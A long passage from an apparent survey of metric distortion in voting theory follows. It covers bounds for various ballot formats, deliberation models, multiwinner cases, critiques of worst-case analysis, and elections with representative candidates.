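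The bound is still 1 + 2λ for a path of any length. Charikar and colleagues had shown that this bound holds if a certain inequality is true for every split of the candidates into two groups, one containing w and the other containing o and k. Any path from w to k must cross from the first group to the second, and the step that crosses gives the inequality. By contrast, each majority step adds 2 to the bound.

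Lin and Wang prove that at λ = √2 some candidate always passes this test against every rival. For five or six candidates, a computer-assisted proof shows that λ can be as low as 1.167, which gives a distortion bound of 3.3346. With four or fewer candidates, the best bound is 3.

The lower bound uses one table of vote counts for 17 candidates. For each candidate, some set of ballots produces this table and is consistent with a metric in which that candidate's total distance to the voters is 3.1828 times the minimum. A deterministic rule that uses only the table must pick the same winner in all these elections, so its distortion is at least 3.1828. The best such rule therefore has a distortion between 0.18 and 0.83 higher than the best deterministic rule that uses the full rankings.

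### Counts for three or four candidates at a time

Charikar and colleagues also study rules that are given, for every set of k candidates, the number of voters who rank them in each order. They do so partly because developers who train language models on human preferences ask people to compare or rank a few outputs at a time. They give a deterministic rule whose distortion approaches 3 as k grows. It needs only the number of voters who like each candidate best and least in each set, and asking voters for those two choices is easier than asking for a ranking.

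Lotteries gain more. To prove the limits of 3, 7/3 and 11/5 for pairs, triples and sets of four, Cai and colleagues hide the best candidate in a crowd. Let the voters rank all the other candidates in random order, and place o so that every small set of candidates looks perfectly random as well. For pairs, half of the voters can put o first and the other half last. A rule that counts triples would notice this, because o is never in the middle. But suppose a quarter of the voters put o first and the rest rank o above exactly a third of the others. In a triple with o, the chance that o comes first is then

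1/4 + 3/4 · (1/3)² = 1/3,

and the chance that o comes last is 3/4 · (2/3)² = 1/3. So o looks like any other candidate, and with many candidates the lottery almost never elects o. The voters who put o first may be located exactly at o. If their share is p, the ratio approaches 1 + 1/(1 − p), which is 3 for p = 1/2 and 7/3 for p = 1/4. For sets of four, the largest share that stays hidden is 1/6, with another 1/6 putting o last and the rest putting o in the middle, and the ratio is 11/5.

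### First choices and short ballots

If voters name only their first choice, the best distortion a deterministic rule can guarantee is 2m − 1, where m is the number of candidates. When all candidates have equally many first places, the vote-splitting example applies whichever candidate wins. A randomized rule can guarantee 3 − 2/m with the same ballots. With ten candidates, the bounds are 19 and 2.8, so randomness matters far more here than with full rankings.

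A second choice cuts the deterministic bound roughly in half. *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* gives an exact formula for the worst ratio of a winner w when each ballot lists two candidates. Let t be the share of ballots that list w. For a rival c, let p(c) be the share that rank w above c, and let f(c) be c's share of first places. The worst ratio is

1 + 2 · max( (1 − t)/t , the largest value of (1 − p(c))/(1 − f(c)) over all rivals c ).

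The first term again comes from vote splitting. If all of w's rivals are at one point, the fraction t of voters who list w are halfway between w and that point, and all other voters are at the rivals' point, the ratio is 2/t − 1. Each ballot lists two of the m candidates, so the average t is 2/m, which gives a ratio of m − 1. The best possible guarantee is exactly m − 1 for six or more candidates. It is 3 for three candidates, about 3.83 for four and 4.12 for five.

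With k choices per ballot, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of 2m/k − 1, and Anagnostides and colleagues prove an upper bound of 6m/k + 1. New York City's ballots allow five choices, so in a race with ten candidates the best guarantee a deterministic rule can give is between 3 and 13. That range is too wide for us to conclude much about whether longer ballots would help.

### Samples, rounds and short messages

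Polling fewer voters can also save effort. Anagnostides and colleagues show that a random sample of order m/ε² voters is enough for a distortion of at most 3 + ε with 99 per cent probability, and that order log(m)/ε² is enough for 5 + ε with a version of Copeland's rule. These sample sizes don't depend on the size of the electorate. The guarantee covers the sample's winner even if it differs from the winner among all voters, as it often will in a close race.

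Another way is to ask each voter for less at a time. Plurality Veto needs only a first choice and one veto from each voter, but the voters take turns, so an electorate of a million needs about a million rounds. Collecting full rankings takes only one round, but each voter must rank every candidate. *Tree Plurality Veto* describes a compromise that takes r rounds and has distortion at most 2r − 1, for any r of at least 2.

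Suppose there are 100 candidates and each is somebody's first choice. In the first round, everyone names their favourite, and the rule divides the candidates into ten groups of ten. In the second round, the voters whose favourite is in a group rank its ten candidates, and Plurality Veto picks a winner for each group. In the third round, everyone ranks the ten group winners, and Plurality Veto picks the final one. Each voter ranks ten candidates twice instead of a hundred at once, and the distortion is at most 5.

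Each level of the tournament adds 2 to the bound. The matching argument for Plurality Veto bounds the winner's cost by 2 · SC(o) plus the sum of the voters' distances to their favourites among the remaining candidates. Each voter's favourite is no farther away than the winner of their own group, whose cost was bounded at the previous level. At the bottom level, everyone has their first choice and the bound is 1.

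Any deterministic procedure with distortion at most α requires at least on the order of n/α bits of communication in total, even with two candidates and unlimited rounds.

### Ballots that show strength of preference

The bounds also fall when voters report something about distances. Knowing only the candidates' positions does not lower the deterministic bound. In the evenly split election with two candidates, the bound stays at 3 even when the candidates are known to be two units apart.

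*Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2023) combines the map with approval ballots. Each voter approves every candidate who is at most α times as far away as the voter's favourite. The rule elects the candidate w with the smallest total distance to the voters' approved sets, where the distance to a set is the distance to its nearest candidate. The proof bounds each voter's distance to w by going through that nearest candidate.

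- If v approves o, the approved candidate is at most α times as far from v as the favourite is, and so at most α · d(v,o) away. The set's distance to o is zero.
- If v does not approve o, the favourite is closer than d(v,o)/α, so every approved candidate is closer than d(v,o). The set's distance to o is less than (1 + 1/α) · d(v,o), by way of the favourite.

Since w has the smallest total distance to the sets, replacing the sets' distances to w with their distances to o can only raise the bound. The ratio is therefore at most the larger of α and 2 + 1/α. The two are equal at α = 1 + √2, so the distortion is at most about 2.414, and no deterministic rule with this input does better. If the rule also has the rankings, the known lower bound is only 2. With approvals alone, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of voters.

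Strength can also go into the ranking itself. Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, let voters mark a preference between two neighbouring candidates on the ballot as strong if the nearer one is at most α times as far away as the other. If marking is voluntary, the bound stays at 3, because the voters may mark nothing. If it is mandatory, a missing mark is informative too, and the distortion is at least

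1 + 2 · max( α , (1 − α^h)/(1 + α^h) ), where h is m/2, rounded down.

For two candidates, this is lowest at α ≈ 0.41, where it is about 1.83. It approaches 3 as α approaches 1. For any fixed α, it also approaches 3 as the number of candidates grows, because small gaps between neighbouring candidates on a ballot compound. For example, with α = 1/2, ten candidates and two voters who have opposite rankings and mark nothing, the rule has to elect someone in the lower half of one voter's ballot. Each unmarked step can nearly double that voter's distance, so after five steps the winner can be almost 32 times as far away as the voter's favourite. If the other voter is equally far from everyone, the ratio of the winner's total distance to the favourite's can approach 95/33, or about 2.88.

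Abbaszadeh and colleagues find a rule with distortion well below 3 when every voter's first strong mark comes near the top of the ballot. They consider this realistic, since people often sort candidates into a few good ones and the rest. They also show that in some elections, ignoring the marks increases distortion by a factor that approaches 3 as the number of candidates grows, even when marking is voluntary. So voluntary marks can be useful although they don't improve the worst-case bound of 3.

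### Voters who talk to each other

In the evenly split election, the voters halfway between the candidates barely prefer one to the other, and a conversation could reveal this. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) models such conversations. For every pair of candidates, many randomly drawn small groups discuss which is better, and Copeland's rule combines their decisions. In the averaging model, a group picks the candidate with the smaller total distance to its members. In the random-choice model, it picks each candidate with probability proportional to the strength of feeling on that side.

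| Group size | Averaging model | Random-choice model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.414 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.31 |
| 4 | no separate bound | 1.91 |

These are upper bounds. Without conversation, Copeland's rule guarantees a distortion of at most 5. Talking in pairs helps a great deal when 51 voters are halfway between a and b and 50 are at b, because b then wins every pair that includes one of the 50, about three quarters of all pairs. Pairs do badly when 70 voters are at b and 30 are at a. The two voters in a mixed pair feel equally strongly, so tiny differences in distance can tip all the mixed pairs towards a. Then a wins 51 per cent of the pairs, although the voters' total distance is 140 to a and 60 to b. In groups of three, b wins whenever at least two members are at b, which happens 78 per cent of the time.

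The groups have to discuss two candidates at a time. If they could name any candidate, each group might have its own favourite that is far from everyone else, and the ratio would still approach 3.

These numbers depend on the optimistic assumption that, in conversation, people with mild preferences yield to people with strong ones. Goel and colleagues prove weaker bounds, closer to the one for random dictatorship, for versions in which people respond less to how strongly others feel. In theory, very large groups would bring the distortion close to 1, but psychologists find that people start to conform in groups of about five. The 2025 paper *Deliberation via Matching* also has voters deliberate in pairs, but it chooses the pairs carefully and leaves each voter's own ranking unchanged.

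### Several winners

With several winners, one natural measure is each voter's distance to the nearest winner. Rankings can then fail to give any finite guarantee. Suppose four voters submit the ballots abcd, bacd, cdab and dcab, and the rule must choose three winners. If it leaves out a or b, the ballots are consistent with c and d being at the same point, a and b being one unit apart, the two pairs being very far from each other, and each voter being located at their first choice. The committee a, b, c would have put every voter at distance 0 from a winner, but the chosen committee leaves one voter at distance 1, so the ratio is infinite. If the rule leaves out c or d, the same argument applies with the pairs swapped. A lottery over committees doesn't help.

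The guarantees are better when the benchmark is the best single candidate, o. Researchers have proved that every election has five candidates such that no outsider is preferred to all five by a majority. At least half of the voters then have one of the five at least as near as o, and the argument for a Condorcet winner carries over almost unchanged. For each such voter v, one of the five is within 2 · d(v,o) of o. Every other voter u can be paired with a different such v, and is then within d(u,o) + 2 · d(v,o) of one of the five, going by way of o. The total distance to the nearest of the five is therefore at most 3 · SC(o).

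This does not give a single-winner rule with distortion below 3, because a set made up of a Condorcet winner and four terrible candidates also passes the test, and a random draw from those five could be arbitrarily bad. The two problems do share methods. Cai and colleagues took the functions g behind their bound of 2.1248 from research on these sets of candidates, and stable lotteries come from the study of fair committees.

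### Best known bounds by input

The table covers elections with one winner. A range means the best possible guarantee is not yet known, and a dash means the research described here gives no separate bound.

| What the rule uses | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| m − 1 majority contests | order log m | – |
| All majority contests, without margins | 5 | 4 |
| Vote counts for pairs | 3.1828 to 3.8284 | 3 |
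| Counts of rankings of three candidates | 3 to 3.8284 | 7/3 |
| Counts of rankings of four candidates | 3 to 3.8284 | 11/5 |
| First choices | 2m − 1 | 3 − 2/m |
| First two choices, six or more candidates | m − 1 | at most 3 − 2/m |
| Full rankings | 3 | 2.1126 to 2.1248 |
| Full rankings with voluntary strong marks | 3 | – |
| Threshold approvals and distances between candidates | 2.414 | – |
| Verdicts of groups of three, averaging model | 1.67 to 2.78 | – |
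| Verdicts of groups of four, random-choice model | 1.37 to 1.91 | 1.18 to 1.91 |

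## The case that worst-case bounds are too pessimistic, and the replies

Several researchers object to ranking voting rules by their worst-case distortion bounds. Data could confirm or refute the objections that are claims about real elections, but it can't settle the ones about what distortion measures.

### A ranking that defies judgement

Random dictatorship has lower worst-case distortion (3) than Copeland's rule (5), and Borda, which uses the whole ballot, has the same worst case as plurality, which uses only first choices. Goyal and Sarmasarkar say results in the field "often lack interpretability" because they conflict so strongly with what people usually think of these rules. The conflict is sharper in the older model with normalised utilities, where plurality is as good as a deterministic rule can be, while Copeland's rule and Borda have unbounded distortion. According to *Utilitarian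 Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, such findings have limited the framework's influence on the design of real voting systems.

The worst-case bounds of 3 for random dictatorship and 5 for Copeland's rule come from different elections, and neither rule is better in every election. Random dictatorship does worst when 99 voters are at o and one voter is halfway between o and a rival. Copeland's rule elects o there, and o's ratio is at most 1.02 under any distances consistent with those ballots. In the 101-voter election where Copeland's rule has a ratio of 4.85, random dictatorship has an expected ratio of 1.99 under the same distances.

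The two numbers also measure different things, because the 3 is an average over the random draw. In the election with 99 voters at o, one draw in a hundred elects a candidate with a ratio of 199, while Copeland's rule never elects one with a ratio above 5. Charikar and colleagues accept that people dislike leaving important decisions to chance, since bad luck could be calamitous, but point out that people do use lots to break ties and to choose citizens' assemblies. A lottery's probabilities can also represent shares of a budget or of time in office, in which case the voters actually get the average.

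One advantage of random dictatorship is that no voter can gain by lying, because a ballot matters only if the rule draws it, and then its first choice wins. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no deterministic rule has this property when three or more candidates can win, unless a single voter dictates the result. The model assumes honest ballots, so the guarantee of 5 for Copeland's rule depends on voters being honest even when they could gain by lying.

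The ordering of deterministic rules is less odd. Cai and colleagues note that Copeland's rule, which dates back to Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century, has the lowest distortion of the rules that predate the framework. Borda's tie with plurality is harder to defend. It comes from the slate of similar candidates in Borda's bad election, and whether it should count against Borda depends on the political question of how easily a party could arrange such a slate.

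### A bound is not a forecast

A worst-case bound doesn't show how often elections come near it. In simulations by Frank and Lederer, two kinds of maximal lottery with bounds of 3 and 4 had almost the same average distortion, while random dictatorship, whose bound is also 3, often did clearly worse.

An election with two candidates, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose a share s ≥ 1/2 of the voters prefer a. Majority rule elects a, and its worst-case ratio is 2/s − 1. Random dictatorship has a worst-case expected ratio of 1 + 2s, which occurs when a's supporters are located at a and everyone else is halfway between the candidates.

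| Share preferring a | Majority rule | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 55% | 2.64 | 2.10 |
| 60% | 2.33 | 2.20 |
| 70% | 1.86 | 2.40 |
| 80% | 1.50 | 2.60 |
| 99% | 1.02 | 2.98 |

Both rules have a worst-case distortion of 3, which majority rule reaches at the 50 per cent end of the table and random dictatorship at the 100 per cent end. Their distortions are equal at a majority of 61.8 per cent. If all majorities between 50 and 100 per cent were equally common, the average would be 1.77 for majority rule and 2.5 for random dictatorship. If majorities were instead spread evenly between 50 and 60 per cent, the averages would be 2.65 and 2.1, and random dictatorship would do better. Choosing between the rules on these grounds requires knowing how close elections usually are.

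Worst-case bounds can show that one rule does better than another in some elections. Copeland's bound of 5 is exact and Plurality Veto guarantees at most 3, so there are elections in which Copeland's winner has nearly five times the lowest possible total distance and Plurality Veto's winner has at most three times. The bounds don't show that Plurality Veto will do better in the next election or in most elections, or that Copeland's winner will have five times the total distance of the best candidate.

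Distortion on a profile removes some of this problem, because it is specific to the election at hand. But it is still an upper bound, because it is calculated using the worst distances consistent with the ballots.

### Unrealistic elections

Frank and Lederer found average distortion mostly between 2 and 2.5 in their simulations, and they conclude that worst-case bounds are "too pessimistic for more realistic profiles". They tested this empirical claim by averaging over ballots while keeping the worst-case distances.

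Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023), in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, work with utilities. They keep the worst case over ballots but average over the utilities that could lie behind them. They imagine a policy maker choosing a voting rule for a town. A promise that the result will be good on average, before anyone votes, is weak, because the town may get ballots for which the rule probably picks a bad winner, and a newspaper can report that. So the policy maker wants a low expected loss for every possible set of ballots. A guarantee for every set of utilities would be stronger, but Gonczarowski and colleagues call it overkill, because nobody ever learns the utilities and so no newspaper could report a failure. That is reasonable for a policy maker who fears bad press, but a bad choice harms voters whether or not anyone can prove it.

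| Approach | Ballots | Distances or utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Metric distortion | worst case | worst case |
| Frank and Lederer | average over simulated or real elections | worst case |
| Gonczarowski and colleagues | worst case | average over random draws |
| Goyal and Sarmasarkar | random, given the distances | worst case |

An average-case analysis has to assume a distribution of utilities, and its results depend on that distribution. Gonczarowski and colleagues assume that every utility is drawn independently from the same distribution. Majority rule is then the best rule for two candidates, whatever the distribution. For more than two candidates, Boutilier and colleagues had shown that the rule with the highest expected total utility is a scoring rule. Each position in a voter's ranking earns points equal to the expected utility of the candidate ranked there. If utilities are uniform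 between 0 and 1, these points are evenly spaced, so the rule is Borda count.

Since the distribution of utilities is usually unknown, Gonczarowski and colleagues propose binomial voting, which assigns points without using the distribution. With three candidates the points are 7, 4 and 1, which again give the same results as Borda, and with five they are 31, 26, 16, 6 and 1. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their median is ν, the rule achieves at least a fraction ν/2 of the highest possible expected total. For the uniform distribution, that fraction is a quarter.

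In the bad election for Borda, 80 voters rank a, b1, b2, b3, b4 and 20 voters rank b1, b2, b3, b4, a. With uniform utilities, the expected total utility is 70 for both a and b1. Binomial voting elects b1 by 2,700 points to 2,500, although 80 per cent of the voters rank a first. The calculation treats the four b's as unrelated. If they are in fact near-copies, as four nominees of one party might be, a's total distance can be 20 and b1's 180. Worst-case analysis allows for this, while independent draws make it very unlikely. Replacing the worst case with an average can therefore hide a real weakness of a rule, and the result is reliable only if the assumed distribution is realistic.

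### Costs that are not distances

Gonczarowski and colleagues also find the metric assumption "arguably difficult to justify in most domains of interest". Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang give an example of their concern in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*. Of 100 voters, 50 have utility 1 for a and 0 for b, and the other 50 have utility 0 for a and 100 for b. If a wins, the voters get a hundredth of the total utility they would have had from b. Flanigan and colleagues think the outcome of a real election may well affect a decisive majority far less than it affects a minority.

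To test the example against the metric assumption, write it as costs. The supporters of a lose 1 if b wins, the supporters of b lose 100 if a wins, and nobody loses anything if their favourite wins. Goel and colleagues proved that a table of costs comes from some metric exactly when every two voters v and v′ and every two candidates c and c′ satisfy

d(v,c) ≤ d(v,c′) + d(v′,c′) + d(v′,c).

Let v be a supporter of b, v′ a supporter of a, c = a and c′ = b. The inequality then requires 100 ≤ 0 + 1 + 0, which is false.

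A metric allows one group to care a hundred times as much as another, but only if the people who barely care are far from both candidates. It excludes a voter who barely cares because neither outcome matters much to them, such as someone without children in a vote on two plans for a school.

Adding 49.5 to every cost in the example makes the costs fit a metric, because the added amount appears once on the left of the inequality and three times on the right. The total costs become 9,950 for a and 5,000 for b, so the ratio falls from 100 to 1.99 while the difference stays at 4,950. Adding a large enough constant to every cost makes any table of costs fit a metric. So the metric assumption amounts to saying that voters' costs are large compared with how much they differ.

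Charikar and colleagues concede that spatial models cannot capture most real situations perfectly, but they cite evidence that such models can be more accurate than other models of preferences. They also mention cases where the distances are literal, such as choosing a site for a public facility. Their main reply, which Cai and colleagues also give, is that the guarantee holds in every consistent metric. This is a good answer to doubts about how many dimensions politics has, but it does not help with the school vote, where no metric describes the voters' costs. Whether the guarantee applies can be tested empirically by checking the inequality above, though it is hard to measure different people's costs on one scale.

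A finite bound is also possible without a metric. Flanigan and colleagues assume that voters are public-spirited and rank candidates by a weighted average of their own utility (weight 1 − γ) and the average utility of all voters (weight γ). In the example above, γ = 0.02 is enough for everyone to prefer b.

In general, suppose half of the voters rank w above x. Each of them satisfies

(1 − γ) · own utility for w + γ · average utility of w ≥ γ · average utility of x,

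and adding up these inequalities shows that x's total utility is at most 2/γ − 1 times w's. Copeland's winner is at most two majority steps from the best candidate, so the rule's distortion is at most (2/γ − 1)². This equals 5 at γ ≈ 0.618 and 9 at γ = 1/2, but it is 361 at γ = 0.1. Flanigan and colleagues also prove that the distortion of plurality and Borda grows in proportion to the number of candidates in this model. Copeland's advantage over those two rules therefore doesn't depend on the metric assumption, although the figure of 5 does.

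### Rules built for a low number

Frank and Lederer complain that many of the newer rules have "little normative appeal" apart from their low distortion. Their examples include Plurality Veto, which doesn't treat voters alike, and its simultaneous version, which can elect a candidate whom everyone ranks below another. The rule with distortion 2.753 illustrates their complaint. With probability 0.552 it uses a maximal lottery, and otherwise it uses RaDiUS with a threshold drawn from a specially chosen distribution between 0.5 and 0.876. Its inventors chose these numbers to make the bound as low as possible.

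Maximal lotteries, by contrast, always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and adding copies of a candidate doesn't change the other candidates' chances. Frank and Lederer argue that these properties are reason enough to prefer them, since the difference in average distortion is small in many of their simulations.

Frank and Lederer first complained in 2024 that rules were being judged by a single number. Proofs, rather than data, show which other properties a rule has, and the complaint has since lost some force. Cai and colleagues argue that the search for lower distortion has often revealed simple and natural ideas that people might otherwise have missed. Plurality Veto can be explained in two sentences, and a later version treats all voters alike. The randomised rules have also become simpler as their bounds fell. An even mixture of two lotteries replaced the rule with the special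 thresholds, and a single lottery then replaced the mixture. The function behind the bound of 2.1248 came from optimisation, but the stable 2-lottery has distortion 7/3 without any tuning.

### Goals other than the total distance

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that minimising total cost is not the only possible goal, and that they assume people's costs can be compared. No experiment can show that the total is the right thing to minimise. Suppose one candidate gives two voters costs of 1 and 3, and another gives each of them a cost of 2. The totals are equal, but most people would call the second candidate fairer.

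Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules*, proved that a candidate with low distortion for the total cost also has a guarantee for other goals. If its distortion for the total is D, then its distortion for the sum of the k largest costs is below D + 2 for every k. With k = 1 only the worst-off voter counts, and with k = n the sum is the total. Cai and colleagues state the result for any symmetric norm, which combines the voters' costs into one number that doesn't depend on which voter has which cost. Examples are the total, the largest cost and the square root of the sum of squares.

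A short proof uses the same four-distance inequality as above. Let a be the winner and c any other candidate.

1. For any voters w and v, d(w,a) ≤ d(w,c) + d(v,c) + d(v,a).
2. Averaging over all v gives d(w,a) ≤ d(w,c) + SC(c)/n + SC(a)/n.
3. Since SC(a) ≤ D · SC(c), this is at most d(w,c) + (1 + D) · SC(c)/n.
4. So a costs each voter at most what c does, plus 1 + D times c's average cost. Spreading costs evenly never raises a symmetric norm, so the norm of the extra part is at most 1 + D times the norm of c's costs. Together, the norm of a's costs is at most 2 + D times the norm of c's.

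A rule with distortion 3 therefore guarantees at most 5 for all these goals, and the bound of 2.1248 becomes 4.1248. Some rules do better. Copeland's rule guarantees 5 for the sums of the k largest costs, the same as for the total, and Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah's Plurality Matching guarantees 3.

The extra 2 is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose 99 of 100 voters prefer a to b, the other voter is at distance 3 from a, and all other distances between voters and candidates are 1. The total cost is 102 for a and 100 for b, but the worst-off voter's cost is 3 under a and 1 under b. Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy use this construction to show that a candidate's ratio for the worst-off voter can be 3 unless every voter ranks that candidate first.

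Under this result, the distortion of plurality and Borda still grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and that of instant runoff still grows slowly. But the result doesn't cover every objective. If a candidate is judged by the distance to the voter at the 25th percentile, counting from the closest, no deterministic rule has a finite distortion bound.

A ratio can also hide how much the voters lose. For elections described earlier, the next table shows the average extra distance per voter divided by the distance between the winner and the best candidate.

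| Bad election for | Total for winner and best | Ratio | Average loss as a share of the distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any deterministic rule, two candidates | 150 and 50 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Plurality, five candidates | 180 and 20 | 9 | 0.80 |
| Copeland's rule, five candidates | 252 and 52 | 4.85 | 0.99 |
| Veto, three candidates | 199 and 1 | 199 | 0.99 |

Measured by ratio, plurality's election is almost twice as bad as Copeland's, and veto's is 41 times as bad as Copeland's. Measured by average loss, Copeland's is as bad as veto's and worse than plurality's. Most of the difference comes from the very small optimal totals.

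The loss itself could not replace the ratio, because doubling all distances doubles the loss without changing the ballots, so no rule could guarantee a limit on it. Dividing the loss by the distance between the two candidates removes the dependence on scale, but by the triangle inequality the result is at most 1 for every rule, even a bad one. The ratio distinguishes between rules much better, but it gives the most weight to elections in which nearly everyone could have been perfectly satisfied.

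## Guarantees when candidates resemble the voters

In the bad elections for plurality, Borda, veto and Copeland's rule, nearly indifferent voters decide the result, and no voter is at the winner's location. Some proofs rule out one of these features by assuming that voters have clear favourites or that candidates come from among the voters. The distances are otherwise still worst-case.

### Voters with a clear favourite

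Anshelevich and Postl call a voter α-decisive, for α between 0 and 1, if the voter's first choice is at most α times as far away as any other candidate. At α = 1 every voter meets the condition. At α = 1/2 the second choice is at least twice as far away as the first, and at α = 0 every voter is located at their first choice.

The matching proof for deterministic rules improves in its last step. It had shown that the winner w costs at most SC(o) plus the sum of d(o, t(u)) over all voters u, where t(u) is u's first choice. If t(u) is o, this distance is zero. Otherwise

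d(o, t(u)) ≤ d(u,o) + d(u, t(u)) ≤ (1 + α) · d(u,o),

where the factor used to be 2. Therefore SC(w) ≤ (2 + α) · SC(o), as Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah prove in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*. The bound is 3 at α = 1, 2.5 at α = 1/2 and 2 at α = 0. It holds for every candidate with a matching, so Plurality Veto has it too. Random dictatorship has the same guarantee.

Decisiveness helps more with only two candidates, where majority rule has distortion 1 + 2α. This is 1 when α = 0, because voters who could otherwise be midway between the candidates must be close to one of them. With many candidates, no deterministic rule can do much better than 2 + α, since the lower bound is 2 + α − 2(1 − α)/m for even m. Decisiveness helps less here because a voter with a clear favourite may still be indifferent among the others, and most voters' favourites lose.

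Plurality can have high distortion even when voters are as decisive as possible, with each located at their first choice. Suppose 80 voters and four similar candidates are at one point, and each of the four is the first choice of 20 voters. Another 20 voters are at candidate b, one unit away. All five candidates tie with 20 first places, and if b wins, the distortion is 80/20 = 4. With m candidates, the same kind of vote splitting gives m − 1.

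Rules that always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one cannot guarantee a ratio below 3, even when candidates resemble the voters. Suppose 100 candidates c1 to c100 each have one voter at their own position, 100 voters are at b, and three are at a. Each c is one unit from both a and b, and every other pair of candidates is two units apart. The voters at the c's are equally far from a and b, and all rank a higher. Candidate a then beats b by 103 to 100 and each c by 102 to 101. But the voters' total distance is 100 · 1 + 100 · 2 = 300 to a and 100 · 1 + 3 · 2 = 106 to b, a ratio of 2.83. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah prove that with elections of this kind the ratio approaches 3 for every α. Replacing a veto rule's winner with the Condorcet winner did not weaken the rule's bound in the general case, but here the rule loses its bound of 2 + α.

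For lotteries, the condition improves the guarantee only when α is below about 0.125, because above that the general guarantee of 2.1248 is lower than 2 + α. Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe (2017), in *Of the People*, doubt that the condition often holds, because it needs either many candidates or tightly clustered voters. Adding candidates may not help, since it brings each voter's second choice closer as well as the first.

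### Groups that elect one of their own

α = 0 is natural when a group elects one of its members, such as a department choosing its head. Each member's distance to themselves is zero, so they all rank themselves first. Plurality can't pick a winner here because everyone gets one vote. Plurality Veto becomes a procedure where members take turns removing the remaining person they like least, until one is left.

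Its guarantee of 2 is nearly the best possible. Suppose ten members form two camps of five, A and B, and everyone ranks their own camp above the other. If the rule elects someone from A, the members of B may all be at one point, with each member of A one unit from everyone else. The winner's total distance to the members is then 4 + 5 = 9, while the total for any member of B is 5, a ratio of 1.8. With a hundred members the ratio is 1.98.

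If the voters are also the candidates and all lie on a line, a rule can always find the best member of the group. Cembrano and Shahkarami (2025) show in *Metric Distortion in Peer Selection* that the order of the members can be worked out from the ballots. Whoever a member ranks last must be at one end of the line, and that person's own ballot lists the group in order from that end. The person in the middle has the lowest total distance to the others, so choosing them gives a distortion of 1. With separate voters and candidates, the distortion cannot be below 3, even on a line.

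Suppose a committee's cost is the sum of everyone's distances to all its members. The ballots still identify the best committee of two. For three or more, however, the later version of *Metric Distortion in Peer Selection* (Cembrano and Shahkarami, 2026) proves that for some group sizes every rule has distortion at least 1.0914. For a committee of k, picking the k members in the middle works well when the committee is small. In a group of 100, this rule's distortion is at most 1.03 for a committee of 10, 1.17 for one of 50 and 1.75 for one of 98.

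If only the distance to the nearest committee member counts, there may be no guarantee. The earlier example with four voters and three winners, where the ratio is infinite, also applies when four people on a line choose three of themselves. The finite bounds improve when the voters are also the candidates, but the ratio can still be infinite.

### Two candidates drawn from the voters

Only a few people stand in most elections, so Cheng and colleagues draw two candidates independently at random from the population of voters and let the majority decide. They take the expected ratio over the draw, and then the worst case over all populations and metrics.

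On a line, the worst-case expected ratio is exactly 4 − 2√2, or about 1.17. In a population close to the worst case, 50 of 100 voters are at −1, 29 are at 0 and 21 are at 1. If the candidates come from the two ends and ties go to the right, the winner's total distance from the voters is 50 · 2 + 29 = 129 and the loser's is 29 + 21 · 2 = 71, a ratio of 1.82. This pairing occurs with probability 2 · 0.50 · 0.21 = 0.21, and in every other pairing the winner is at least as good as the loser, so the expected ratio is 1 + 0.21 · 0.82, or about 1.17.

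Moving voters from the middle to the right end makes the bad pairing more likely but less harmful. With no voters at the right end, the ratio for that pairing would be 3, but the pairing could not occur because no candidate could come from there. On a line, the candidate nearer to the median voter always wins. Of two candidates on the same side of the median, the nearer one is also the better one, so voters can elect the worse candidate only when the two come from opposite sides.

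In other spaces the guarantee is weaker. Suppose 50 voters share one point and the other 50 are scattered so that each is one unit from everybody else. If the scattered voters slightly prefer one another to the people at the point, a scattered candidate ties with a candidate from the point and can win. The scattered candidate's total distance from the voters is 99, while the other candidate's is 50. Half of all draws produce such a contest, so the expected ratio is about 1.5 if the scattered candidate wins the ties.

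Cheng and colleagues conjecture that the worst case is 1.5, but they prove only an upper bound of 2 − 1/652. If no pairing has a ratio close to 3, the average is clearly below 2. If some pairing has a ratio close to 3, almost half of the voters must be very near the better candidate and most of the others must be about equally far from both, which brings the average close to 1.5.

The improvement could come from the random draw alone, so the paper also considers drawing both candidates from a population unlike the voters. Suppose half of the voters are at −1 and half at 0, while candidates are equally likely to come from −1 and 1. Half of the draws have a ratio of 3 and the rest a ratio of 1, so the average is 2, which is the worst possible value on a line or in any other space.

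| Source of the two candidates | On a line | In any metric space |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen as badly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Drawn from a population unlike the voters | 2 | 2 |
| Drawn from the voters | 1.17 | between 1.5 and 1.9985 |

Drawing candidates from the voters accounts for much of the improvement on a line. In general spaces, the proved benefit of representative candidates over other random ones is only 1/652, and the rest depends on the conjecture.

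### Which scoring rules handle many representative candidates

*On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe, 2017) extends the model to m candidates and studies scoring rules. With representative candidates, every rule has expected distortion at most m + 1. The winner can be far from the best location only if at least one of the m candidates is that far away, and this is at most m times as likely as a single randomly drawn voter being that far away. The bound is a large improvement for veto, whose worst-case distortion grows with the number of voters even with three candidates.

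Some rules do much better than m + 1. Borda's expected distortion is at most 16 for any number of candidates, while plurality's and veto's still grow in proportion to m. In the worst case, plurality and Borda both have distortion 2m − 1.

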